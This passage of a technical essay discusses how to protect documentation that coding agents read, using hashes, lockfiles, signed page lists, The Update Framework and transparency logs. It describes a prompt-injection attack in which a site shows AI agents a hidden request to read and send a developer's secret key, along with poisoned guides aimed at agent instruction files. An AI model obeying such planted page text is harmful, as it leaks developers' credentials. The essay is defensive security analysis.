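*RFC 9530*, by Polli and Pardue, is the HTTP standard for sending a hash in the headers, the technical information that accompanies each web response. The Content-Digest header covers the bytes in a single response, and the Repr-Digest header covers the whole document even if the response carries only part of it. If the connection drops and the tool receives half of AcmePay's page, the hash won't match and the tool can try again. The headers are suited to detecting accidental changes, such as those made by a faulty cache or a proxy that rewrites pages. Polli and Pardue warn that they are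 not a general protection against malicious tampering, because an attacker who changes the text can also replace or delete the hash.

### Documentation inside the package

A lockfile already records a hash for every package a programmer installs. According to npm's *package-lock.json* documentation, npm writes the file automatically whenever it changes a project's packages. For each package, the file lists the version, the download address and a hash of the archive, usually SHA-512 but sometimes the older SHA-1. Developers commit the file so that colleagues and servers install exactly the same code. RFC 9530 forbids SHA-1 wherever an attacker might be involved, so an entry that still uses it is worth updating.

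If the publisher includes its documentation in the package, the same hash covers both. Next.js has done this since version 16.2. Its npm package contains the documentation as Markdown files in `node_modules/next/dist/docs/`, and a file called AGENTS.md contains an instruction for agents to read them before writing code. The text changes only when the developer upgrades the framework, so an intruder on the Next.js website can't alter it. Someone who took over the npm account could alter the documentation, but they could also alter the code, so bundling the two adds little risk.

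The main reason for the change was accuracy. Vercel, which develops Next.js, found that models working on older projects suggested functions that those versions didn't have yet. In Vercel's tests, according to Next.js, agents with the bundled manual passed every task, while agents that had to decide when to open a package of instructions passed at most 79%. Vercel was testing its own product, and the tests measured whether the code worked rather than safety. Still, the results suggest that developers can use a fixed text without giving up quality.

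npm checks the archive's hash only during installation. After that, the manual is a folder of ordinary files that another package's install script or the agent could rewrite. According to npm's documentation, someone can edit a file inside an installed package without changing the date npm uses to detect changes. Deleting the folder and reinstalling from the lockfile restores the original text.

AGENTS.md is also outside the hash, because it belongs to the project and not to the package. From version 16.3, Next.js's development server writes its block of instructions there and keeps it up to date. This is convenient, but Shmueli's poisoned guides were meant to gain the same kind of access to CLAUDE.md, so developers should review such changes whichever package makes them. The manual's error pages aren't in the package either. Error messages link to them on the website, so the agent goes back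 online when it is looking for instructions.

Bundling has two further limits for AcmePay. The agent needs the install command before it has the package, so that command has to come from somewhere else. AcmePay can also retire an API call on its own servers while the manual in an installed package still recommends it. A framework that runs entirely on the developer's machines doesn't have the second problem, so bundling suits it better.

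### Which bytes to hash

Two people looking at the same page can record different hashes if they hash different bytes. Polli and Pardue give SHA-256 values for a 19-byte text, `{"hello": "world"}` followed by a line break. The values here are in a compact 44-character notation, cut to the first ten characters.

| Bytes the program hashes | SHA-256 value begins |
|---|---|
| the whole text | `RK/0qy18Ml` |
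| only the last nine bytes | `jjcgBDWNAt` |
| the whole text after Brotli compression | `d435Qo+nKZ` |
| an empty response | `47DEQpj8HB` |

All four hashes are correct, but a tool that stored one and later computed another would falsely report an attack. The last row is worth a special check because a tool that records an empty response on its first visit will later reject the real page.

HTML is poorly suited to hashing because a page's hash can change while its instructions stay the same. A documentation site may put a new single-use security value in every response, rotate its banners or change a menu that appears on every page. Similarly, sites that embedded polyfill.io's script couldn't have used SRI, because the service assembled the script to suit each visitor's browser.

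Markdown versions, which many publishers now offer, are much more stable but still change for trivial reasons. Next.js's Markdown pages include the date of the last update near the top, so a new date alone produces a new hash. Its guide to coding agents was dated May 13, 2026 in Next.js's index that month and October 15 in a later copy. A tool could remove the date line before hashing, but each exception needs a precise rule that both sides follow, and an attacker may be able to hide text in whatever the rule skips.

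A sound procedure for a page with a Markdown version has four steps:

1. Ask for Markdown explicitly and record that choice with the hash. On the Next.js site, the same address returns HTML or Markdown depending on a header in the request.
2. Undo any compression, then hash every remaining byte before trimming or converting anything. Compression programs can turn the same text into different bytes at different settings.
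3. Compare the result with the recorded value, and pass on the bytes that were just checked. If the tool fetches the page a second time for the model, the server can send the genuine page to the check and a false one to the model.
4. Only then cut the text, reformat it or search it.

If the publisher offers only HTML, the tool can convert the page first and hash the result. This removes most of the noise, and the hash then covers what the model will read. But an update to the conversion program can change every page's hash at once, so the record has to include the program's version.

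Hashes are harder to apply in Claude Code, where a second model reads the page and answers a question about it. The answer differs each time, so it can't be checked against a recorded hash. The tool can verify the page before the second model reads it, but that model may still misquote a package name. For install commands, the tool should copy the relevant lines word for word from the verified page.

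Search tools return fragments, and the table shows that a fragment's hash is unrelated to the hash of the whole page. The simplest solution is to use the search only to find the right page, then fetch and check that page in full. If the tool has stored the approved text as well as its hash, it can also check whether the fragment appears in that text word for word. A genuine fragment can still mislead, for example if it contains a command but omits the preceding warning not to use it in a live shop.

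### What pinning costs

A tool that pins a page by its hash accepts only the recorded version. According to WICG's *Signature-based Integrity*, a hash blocks "any malicious or accidental deviation". The draft proposes signatures as a complement, because a signature can approve text written after the developer set up the check. Pinning also blocks AcmePay's own corrections. If AcmePay's sample code leaves out the check on "payment received" messages and AcmePay fixes the page on Tuesday, a tool pinned to Monday's text either refuses the page or keeps serving the flawed sample.

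Programmers have argued for years about the same trade-off in packages. A fixed version blocks malicious updates, as it did for Mintlify in the AsyncAPI attack, but it also blocks security patches. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) simulated how the dependencies of npm projects would have changed over 12 months. As expected, fixing the versions of the packages that a project names directly left it with more outdated and vulnerable code. It could also increase exposure to malicious updates in projects with at least 498 direct and indirect dependencies, which made up 26% of the GitHub repositories in the sample. The paper attributes this increase to the way npm chooses versions when a project's dependencies have their own requirements.

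Documentation has no such version solver, so the surprising half of the result doesn't apply to it. The reason behind that half still partly applies, because a developer who pins the quick-start page hasn't pinned the pages it links to or the packages it names. Pinning the page makes sense only together with a lockfile for the code.

The effort of pinning also depends on how often the text changes. Madatha examined 6,145 agent instruction files on GitHub and found that 58% had never changed since their first commit, partly because many were new. Files like these take little work to keep pinned, but documentation changes more often. If a developer pins 30 pages and each changes once a month, the tool raises about one alarm a day, and within a few weeks the developer will probably approve them all without looking.

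It is therefore better to pin only the few pages that contain install commands, handle secret keys or show how to verify a payment, and to let the agent read the rest live. When a pinned page changes, the tool should show the old and new text side by side, so it must store the text as well as the hash. It should highlight any change to a command, package name or web address. It shouldn't accept other edits automatically, because an attacker can do damage by deleting a safety step without changing any of these.

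A waiting period would further reduce the number of changes the developer has to review. The tool would keep using the stored text for a day after noticing a change, then fetch the page again and ask the developer only if the change was still there. An attack that lasted two hours, like the one on KLAYswap, would never reach the agent. Genuine corrections would also arrive a day late, so the developer needs a way to skip the wait for urgent ones.

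### Using someone else's copy

The allowlist excludes mirrors and third-party indexes because their operators can change the text. A trustworthy hash lets the tool detect any such change. If the developer has recorded the hash of AcmePay's quick-start page, the tool can fetch that page from a company mirror, a search provider's store or a stranger's server, and a matching hash shows that the text is the one the developer recorded. The operator can still refuse to serve the page.

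Checking a page against a stored hash can make a copy safer than the original. If the hash comes from Monday's page and an intruder alters docs.acmepay.example on Wednesday, the official site fails the check, while a mirror that still holds Monday's page passes. A developer who can't rely on finding such a mirror should store the whole page in the project, which takes a few kilobytes. For versions before 16.2, Next.js offers a command that downloads the installed version's documentation into a `.next-docs` folder in the project.

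Hashes can't verify most of Context7's entries, because its snippets and added descriptions don't match any whole page on AcmePay's site. To make its text checkable, an index would have to provide whole, unaltered pages and keep its own additions separate.

The method also needs a hash recorded from the genuine page, which a developer who has never used AcmePay doesn't have. Getting the hash from the mirror would be circular, and getting it from docs.acmepay.example would again depend on every premise about names, connections and servers. AcmePay could instead publish a signed list of the hashes of its current pages, which any mirror could pass along with the text.

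## Signatures, keys and protection against old versions

If AcmePay signs its documentation, a tool needs only AcmePay's public key to check the pages, even on a developer's first visit. The same key works for later corrections, so they don't trigger a warning.

### Signing a list of pages

AcmePay could sign each page separately. But then an intruder could take the genuine guide to test payments, which has a valid signature, and serve it at the address of the guide to live payments. A signed list that pairs each address with a hash prevents this swap. A short one might look like this:

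```
domain:   docs.acmepay.example
version:  42
expires:  2026-12-12
/quickstart.md   3f9a61...
/refunds.md      b07c2e...
```

AcmePay produces the list in four steps:

1. A program hashes every page and writes the list.
2. The program puts the list into a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order and no optional spaces, so that the signer and the tool process the same bytes.
3. An employee reviews what has changed and signs the list with AcmePay's private key, on a computer that isn't part of the website.
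4. AcmePay uploads the pages, the list and the signature.

The tool then works through its own four steps:

1. It fetches the list and the signature, and checks the signature with AcmePay's public key.
2. It confirms that the list names the right domain, that the expiry date hasn't passed, and that the version number is no lower than the last one it accepted.
3. It fetches the page, hashes it and compares the result with the hash listed for that address.
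4. It gives the page to the agent only if every check succeeds.

The model should have no part in verifying signatures. *System for Cryptographic Signing and Verification of Textual Inputs for LLM Agents* (Tretyakov, 2026) describes a checkpoint that checks signatures against a set of trusted keys before any text enters the model's context. If the tool instead passed every page to the model with a note about its signature, an attacker could write "signature valid" at the top of an unsigned page.

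### Where AcmePay keeps the private key

Suppose an intruder takes over the server behind docs.acmepay.example and changes the package name on the quick-start page. The page's hash no longer matches the one in the signed list, so the tool refuses the page. If the intruder also puts the new hash in the list, the signature check fails and the tool still refuses the page. The intruder can't make a new signature because the key is on a small device in an AcmePay employee's desk. The tool would also refuse a false page from the CDN, a route hijacker, or another customer of the documentation host, because none of them could get that page onto a signed list.

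*Trust & Signatures*, a guide to signing files in LLMFeed, a JSON format for agents, suggests storing the private key in the settings of the automatic build. AcmePay's edits would then be signed and published seconds after a reviewer merged them. However, an intruder who controlled the repository, or a package that the build program uses, could also publish signed edits without stealing the key, because the build signs whatever it produces. The signature would still protect against an intruder who had reached only the CDN.

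The Update Framework (TUF), a specification for protecting software updates, forbids using automated keys to approve files that a client may install. It also lets a publisher limit a key to certain paths. If AcmePay's marketing team signed the customer stories with its own key, limited to those pages, a thief who stole that key couldn't approve a new quick-start page.

An offline key helps much less if its holder signs without checking the content. An employee who signs the build's output this way every Friday will also sign a poisoned page, just a few days later than an automatic build would. Rebuilding the pages on a second machine and comparing the hashes is safer, as is signing the Markdown that the reviewers read. The drawback of an offline key is that urgent corrections have to wait for the person who holds it.

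### How the tool gets the public key

The harder problem is getting the right public key to the tool. An attacker who gets the tool to accept his own key as AcmePay's can sign fake documentation without AcmePay's private key. The table compares four sources for the key and shows whether the signature still protects the developer after each kind of attack.

| Where the tool gets the key | Intruder on the documentation server | Stolen registrar account | Hijacked route to the documentation server | Other weaknesses |
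|---|---|---|---|---|
| A file on the same site | no | no | no | none of these attacks needs the real key |
| A DNS record | yes | no | usually | a poisoned resolver can supply a false key |
| The tool itself | yes | yes | yes | the tool's maker has to collect and check every key |
| An identity service such as Sigstore | yes | yes, unless the identity is an email address at the stolen domain | yes | a stolen login, or a failure of the service |

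In LLMFeed's simplest arrangement, the signed file contains the public key used to check it. An attacker can change the text, insert a new public key and sign the file again with the matching private key, and the check will pass. A key from the same site as the file is useful only if the tool saved it on an earlier visit. Saving the key has the same strengths and weaknesses as recording a hash on first use, except that the key still works after AcmePay edits the page.

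An intruder on the web server usually can't change AcmePay's DNS records, so a key stored there remains safe in most server break-ins. It isn't safe in a domain theft like Curve's, because the thieves control the records too. A poisoned resolver can return a false key, but this is less dangerous if the tool fetches the page from AcmePay over HTTPS, since the attacker still lacks a certificate. If the tool fetches the page from a malicious mirror instead, the false key lets the mirror pass off an altered page as genuine. DNSSEC prevents this if the tool's resolver checks it.

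The Update Framework requires client software to ship with its first trusted keys. The developer still has to get a genuine copy of the software, but only once. This approach suits a documentation server that covers one publisher, as AWS's does. For a general tool, someone has to verify the keys of thousands of publishers, and a mistake would affect every user.

AcmePay can replace the keys built into the tool without waiting for a new release of the tool. Suppose the tool ships with version 3 of AcmePay's key file and the current version is 6. The tool fetches versions 4, 5 and 6 in order, and accepts each one only if it is signed by enough of the keys listed in the previous version and enough of the keys listed in the new one. Someone who steals AcmePay's domain through its registrar can't replace the keys this way, because they don't have the old keys.

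The identity service Sigstore ties a signature to a login account, such as an email account, instead of a long-lived key. The signer logs in, and Sigstore issues a certificate for a key that is valid for only a few minutes and records the signature in a public log. AcmePay therefore has no permanent key to lose. The tool still has to know which account should sign AcmePay's pages, so the distribution problem remains. However, people can check an email address more easily than a string of random characters. If the address ends in acmepay.example, a thief who controls the domain's registrar account can redirect its mail and try to reset the password. An account that belongs to an automatic build has the same weakness as a build key.

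I think the most practical approach for a general tool is to get the key from DNS on the first visit, store it, and then accept a new key only if it is signed with the old one. An attacker who stole the domain could then deceive only tools that had never visited AcmePay.

### Two keys out of three

AcmePay can give keys to three employees and tell tools to require signatures from any two. Suppose each key has a 5% chance of falling into an attacker's hands in a given year, and the three thefts are independent. The attacker needs at least two keys:

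3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.007125 + 0.000125 = 0.00725

With two of the three signatures required, the risk is about 0.7%, roughly a seventh of the risk with one key. Requiring all three would reduce it to about 0.01%, but then one lost key would stop AcmePay from publishing. If each employee also had a 5% chance of losing a key each year, AcmePay would be unable to sign in about 14% of years if it required all three signatures, compared with 0.7% if it required two.

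The thefts may not be independent. The three employees may use the same model of laptop, keep backups in the same password manager or install the same malicious update. If there is a 1% chance of an event that exposes all three keys at once, the total risk rises to about 1.7%, more than double the risk from independent thefts alone. An attacker may not need to steal any keys if two employees sign whatever a colleague sends them.

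Three keys of the same type also share any weakness in that type's cryptography. If one of the weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed affects that type, an attacker might be able to forge all three signatures. The Update Framework allows keys of different types, but two of its three standard types, Ed25519 and ECDSA, rely on elliptic curves, and the third is RSA. At least two of AcmePay's three keys would therefore still rely on the same kind of mathematics. Mixing types would still help if the flaw were in RSA and only one key used it.

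### Old lists and withheld updates

In October, AcmePay's quick-start page recommended version 3.1 of its package. In November, AcmePay found a serious flaw in that version and changed the page to recommend 3.2. October's page and list still have a valid signature, so a malicious mirror can serve them to an agent in December, which is called a rollback attack. In a freeze attack, the mirror keeps sending the list that the tool already has, so the tool does not detect that AcmePay has published a newer one.

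The Update Framework addresses both attacks by dividing the signed list into four files. The last column gives plausible intervals for AcmePay.

| File | What it contains | When AcmePay signs it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | the public keys that may sign each file | once a year |
| Targets | the hash and size of every page | at every edit |
| Snapshot | the version number of every current targets file | at every edit |
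| Timestamp | the hash and version number of the current snapshot | every day, automatically |

The tool first checks the timestamp file and rejects it if the signature is wrong, the expiry date has passed, or the version number is lower than that of the last one the tool accepted. It then uses the timestamp to check the snapshot, the snapshot to check the targets file, and the targets file to check the page. When several teams sign their own targets files, the snapshot keeps an attacker from combining one team's current file with another team's old one.

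The rollback fails because October's timestamp expired that month. The freeze fails a day after it begins, when the tool's latest timestamp expires. The tool still doesn't have the new page, because anyone who controls the connection can block every reply, but it can detect the problem and report it.

Separate keys limit the damage if an intruder gets the key that signs the daily timestamp. This may well happen, because a program has to do the signing. The intruder could hide updates by approving the same snapshot every day, but couldn't approve a false page. The intruder could also issue a timestamp with version number one million, which would make tools reject AcmePay's next real one as too old. To recover, AcmePay replaces the key in the root file, and the tools then delete their stored timestamp and snapshot.

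Version numbers don't protect an agent that runs in a temporary cloud environment, because the tool starts with no record of earlier versions. Such an agent depends entirely on expiry dates, so an attacker can serve it any old page whose timestamp is still valid. The sample files in the framework's specification all expire on January 1, 2030. A publisher who copied that date into a real timestamp would have almost no protection against a freeze attack.

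Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls this regular signing "by far the most controversial part of TUF" because it addresses a fairly narrow threat. The criticism is fair for pages served directly from docs.acmepay.example over HTTPS, since an attacker would also have to defeat the certificate check or break into the server. It is less convincing for mirrors, caches and third-party indexes, which can fall behind even without an attack. But if timestamps last a day and AcmePay's signing program breaks on a Friday evening, every agent will refuse the documentation until someone notices, so I would let timestamps for documentation last about a week.

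### Proposals for text that agents read

Several people have proposed signature formats for agents. *Agentic Reasoning Protocol (ARP)* (Deforth, 2026) describes a signed JSON file in which a company states facts about itself. The company publishes the public key in a DNS record, and the recommended lifetime of a signature is 90 days. The checker looks up the key at the domain it originally requested, even after a redirect, so an attacker can't use an open redirect to make it accept another site's key. The signature also covers the file's expiry date, which prevents what Deforth calls a "zombie payload" attack, in which someone revives an expired file by changing its date.

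ARP allows only Ed25519 keys, so publishers would have to wait for a new version of the protocol if that algorithm were broken. The draft calls for the raw 32-byte key, but its sample DNS record begins with the header of a longer format, so two programmers could easily write incompatible software from the same document.

Serra (2026), in *The "mcp" URI Scheme and MCP Server Discovery Mechanism*, proposes a standard file that tells an agent where a domain's MCP server is. The file can carry a signature, again with the key in DNS, but clients may ignore the signature. Serra warns that the signature doesn't prove that the file is current. The file can include an expiry date, after which the client must fetch it again, but the draft doesn't specify what the client should do if the server returns the same expired file. The signature covers only the description of the server, and the documentation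 that the server later sends is unsigned.

LLMFeed lets a publisher sign only selected parts of a file, such as the title. This is convenient when other sections change often, but a tool that reports "valid signature" without listing the signed parts could badly mislead people. LLMFeed can't sign Markdown, so it doesn't help with the Markdown pages and llms.txt files that coding agents usually read.

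HTTP Message Signatures, published as RFC 9421 in 2024, is the most established of these formats. A server or client signs chosen parts of a web message, and can cover the text by signing the Content-Digest header from RFC 9530. Whoever uses the standard has to arrange key distribution themselves. If AcmePay's server signs each response as it sends it, the key has to be on that server, where an intruder can use it. AcmePay could avoid this by signing only the digest, in advance. The best-known use of the standard with agents is for requests rather than responses. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs the requests it sends so that websites can recognise it.

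| Proposal | What the signature covers | Where the checker gets the key | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARP | a company's claims about itself | DNS | an individual's draft from April 2026, due to expire that October |
| MCP discovery | the description of an MCP server | DNS | an individual's draft from March 2026, due to expire that September; a sample implementation with a Python library and plugins for two website systems |
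| LLMFeed | chosen parts of a JSON file | the file itself, or DNS | community documentation and working signing tools |
| HTTP Message Signatures | chosen parts of a web request or response | whatever the user arranges | an internet standard, in use for identifying agents |

An individual can submit a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, without the IETF endorsing it. There seem to be no adoption figures for ARP, the MCP discovery draft or LLMFeed. New proposals keep appearing, such as *WebProof Provenance Protocol* (Reilly, 2026), a September draft for recording the origin of web content that expires in March 2027. A publisher that wanted to sign its manual today would get more from The Update Framework, which treats the files it protects as plain bytes and so works for Markdown pages as well as software.

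### Different pages for agents

A server can often tell an agent from a person and send each a different page. *A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025) lists several signs of an agent, including the name a program sends with its request, the network it connects from and traces of browser automation software. Some companies publish these details so websites can recognise their agents.

Zychlinski, of the security company JFrog, built a small site with a page of API documentation. The site showed people an ordinary page but showed AI agents a request to authenticate themselves with a secret key stored on the developer's computer, along with the command for reading it. The attack worked in the coding tool Cursor with all three models tested, Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zychlinski doesn't report how many times he ran it, and these models date from 2025, so the result shows that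 the method can work, but not how often it would work now. SPLX, another security company, used the same method with a résumé, changing one candidate's page only for AI visitors.

An attack that shows agents a different page from the one people see is hard to investigate, because anyone who checks the page in a browser will see nothing wrong. Zychlinski suggests that agents vary their identifying details to look more like people, but signing their requests makes them easier to recognise. Websites have good reasons to want those signatures, and I doubt that agents will become anonymous.

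Many publishers deliberately send Markdown to agents and HTML to people, so a difference between the two pages isn't necessarily malicious. AcmePay's signed list should include the hash of each version, so that an intruder on the server can't show agents a false page without the hash check failing. But someone with the signing key can still sign one list for agents and another for everybody else, and each list will pass every check when examined on its own.

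### Public logs

A public log can expose the second list. The tool accepts a signed list only with proof that the log contains it, so an attacker can't show agents a false list without also putting it where AcmePay can find it.

Such logs usually store their entries in a Merkle tree. Take a log with four entries, A, B, C and D. The log's operator hashes each entry, hashes the results in pairs, and hashes those two results together. The final hash is the root, which the operator signs:

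root = H( H( H(A), H(B) ), H( H(C), H(D) ) )

To prove that C is in the log, the operator sends H(D) and the combined hash of A and B. The tool hashes C, combines the three values and compares the result with the signed root. An operator who had left C out couldn't supply hashes that produce the right root. Doubling the number of entries adds one hash to the proof, so 20 hashes are enough for 2^20 (1,048,576) entries. In *tlog* (2026), the log software for the Go programming language, each hash is 32 bytes, so a 20-hash proof takes 640 bytes.

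Go has for years used a log of this kind, called the checksum database, to protect its packages, which it calls modules. When a project has no recorded hash for a public module, the `go` command gets one from the log instead of assuming the first download is correct. According to the Go project, the command first checks that the entry is in the log and that the log still contains everything it contained before.

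A shared log of hashes fixes the main weakness of recording a hash on first use. If a developer first downloads a module during an attack, the mismatch with the hash other people's computers have been using exposes the altered file. This protection fails if the attacker's file is the first one logged for that version, because everyone then receives the same file and the hashes match. It also depends on a version never changing after publication. Documentation pages change under the same address, so a log of documentation can't treat a second hash as a sign of tampering. It can only show every version for someone to review.

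The operator of a log could cheat by showing an agent one tree and AcmePay another. Independent auditors make this risky. Source Spotter's *Checksum Database Auditor* had verified all 50,138,204 entries in Go's log by February 15, 2026, and listed no inconsistencies. Developers can also send Source Spotter the signed root that their computer received to check whether it belongs to the same log. A proof in a log the size of Go's takes at most 26 hashes.

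People have already adapted Go's log for other files. A small tool called getsum.pub takes the hash that a publisher posts beside a file and wraps it in an artificial Go module, which Go's log then records. AcmePay could use getsum.pub today for a manual whose address includes a version number, but it would then rely on a service that Google runs for a different purpose.

### The web integrity proposal

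Web Application Integrity, Consistency and Transparency (WAICT) would bring signed logs to ordinary websites. *Improving the trustworthiness of Javascript on the Web*, by Rosenberg of Cloudflare, describes the design. A site lists the hashes of its files in a manifest and records the manifest's hash in a public log. Independent organisations, called witnesses, check that each site's history has only grown, and sign the result. The browser accepts the site's files only if they match the manifest and the manifest is in the log. Rosenberg estimates that the basic entries for 100 million sites would take about 26 gigabytes, so storage wouldn't be a serious obstacle.

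Rosenberg suggests that the witnesses' signatures expire after about a week, to limit how long a site can keep serving an old version. Browsers would carry a list of participating sites so that an intruder could not just turn the system off. A site could leave the list only after a public notice had stood for a waiting period, such as 24 hours. The intruder would have to either log the malicious files or leave the site broken for a day.

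A log alone doesn't stop an attack, because an attacker who has AcmePay's signing key can log a false list and serve it at once. AcmePay may find the entry only after agents have installed the package. A documentation tool could adopt the waiting period and use only lists that have been in the log for at least a day, except for urgent corrections. Curve noticed its hijacking within about 25 minutes, so a day should be enough time for a publisher that monitors the log to notice a false list.

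WAICT is still experimental. Mozilla's *Trustworthy JavaScript for the Open Web* (2026) announced an early prototype in May, in the test version of Firefox and only for people who change a setting. That spring, Mozilla's tracking page, *Web Application Integrity, Consistency, and Transparency (WAICT)*, listed 12 open issues that the work depended on. In June, Huigens (2026) still described the specifications as drafts, though he thought the project was more likely to succeed than an older approach. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *WEBCAT*, a browser add-on with similar aims, had 32 users that month.

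Even a finished WAICT wouldn't protect a coding agent directly, because the browser runs the checks and documentation tools mostly fetch pages without a browser. Developers would have to build the same checks into the tools.

### Missing signatures and failed checks

An intruder who can't forge AcmePay's signature can still delete it. If the tool then treats the page like any other unsigned page, signing gives no protection. The tool therefore has to know from a source other than the page that AcmePay signs its documentation.

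ARP lets a domain's owner publish the setting `p=reject` in DNS, which tells checkers to refuse unsigned files. The setting is optional, and by default checkers accept unsigned files. The draft doesn't distinguish between a domain without the setting and a DNS query that gets no answer, so an attacker who can block the query may be able to make checkers treat the setting as absent. For a service like AcmePay, it is simpler to record "signature required" next to the official domain in the developer's own allowlist.

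A flaw in the MCP Registry, a public list of MCP servers, shows how software can skip a check that it can't complete. Some servers come as container images, which are programs packaged with everything they need to run. Before listing one, the registry looks for a label on the image that names the server, as evidence that the person listing it controls the image. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-45781* (2026), the registry skipped this check and accepted the listing if the service storing the image replied that it had received too many requests. For npm, PyPI and the other package types, the registry treated the same reply as an error and refused the listing.

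The registry's maintainers fixed the flaw in version 1.7.9. Its severity score is 3.5 out of 10, and GitHub's *GHSA-2V5F-5R6W-P67R* (2026) notes that the maintainers lowered the rating after reviewing the report. The low score seems reasonable, because an attacker could list somebody else's image under his own name but couldn't change the image. In a documentation tool, the same mistake could let a false install command through. An attacker may also be able to cause the failure, for example by flooding the log's server with requests until it stops responding.

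A tool that can't reach the key or the log should therefore try again and then refuse, at least for pages that contain install commands or deal with secret keys. An outage at the log would then interrupt work on every service that requires signatures. The tool can reduce these interruptions by storing recent proofs and accepting them until they expire. AcmePay can also upload the proof beside its list, as WAICT's design requires, so that the tool doesn't have to contact the log during a lookup.

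### Whether publishers will sign

Few publishers are likely to do any of this soon. Signing takes work, brings in no customers and can go wrong publicly. Rosenberg cites HPKP, an abandoned standard that let websites tell browsers which keys to accept, as a system that could accidentally lock a site in. A publisher that lost its keys could make its site unreachable. A small documentation team could reasonably decide that losing a signing key is more likely than someone breaking into its server.

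Documentation hosts could sign their customers' pages by default, much as Wix supplies its customers' llms.txt files. But a host that signs automatically keeps its keys online, so an intruder could sign false pages for every customer. Default signing would protect against tampering at the CDN, mirrors and indexes, but would do little about a breach like the ones the Mintlify researchers demonstrated.

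A developer who uses AcmePay benefits as soon as AcmePay signs its documentation, even if nobody else does. Payment and login services have the most to lose from a false install command, and they already employ people who manage cryptographic keys, so I expect documentation signing to start with them, if it happens at all.

The reply I find most convincing is that a log can work without the publishers' cooperation. Go's log covers every public module, whether or not the author knows about the log. An independent service could do something similar for documentation. It could fetch the Markdown pages of a few thousand important services several times a day, from several countries, once as a browser and once as a coding agent, and log the hashes. A tool could then check the page it received against the log. This would expose a page served only to agents or only along a hijacked route, and AcmePay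 wouldn't have to manage any keys. The check wouldn't establish that AcmePay had approved the text, and if an intruder changed the page for everyone, the altered version would pass once the service had logged it.
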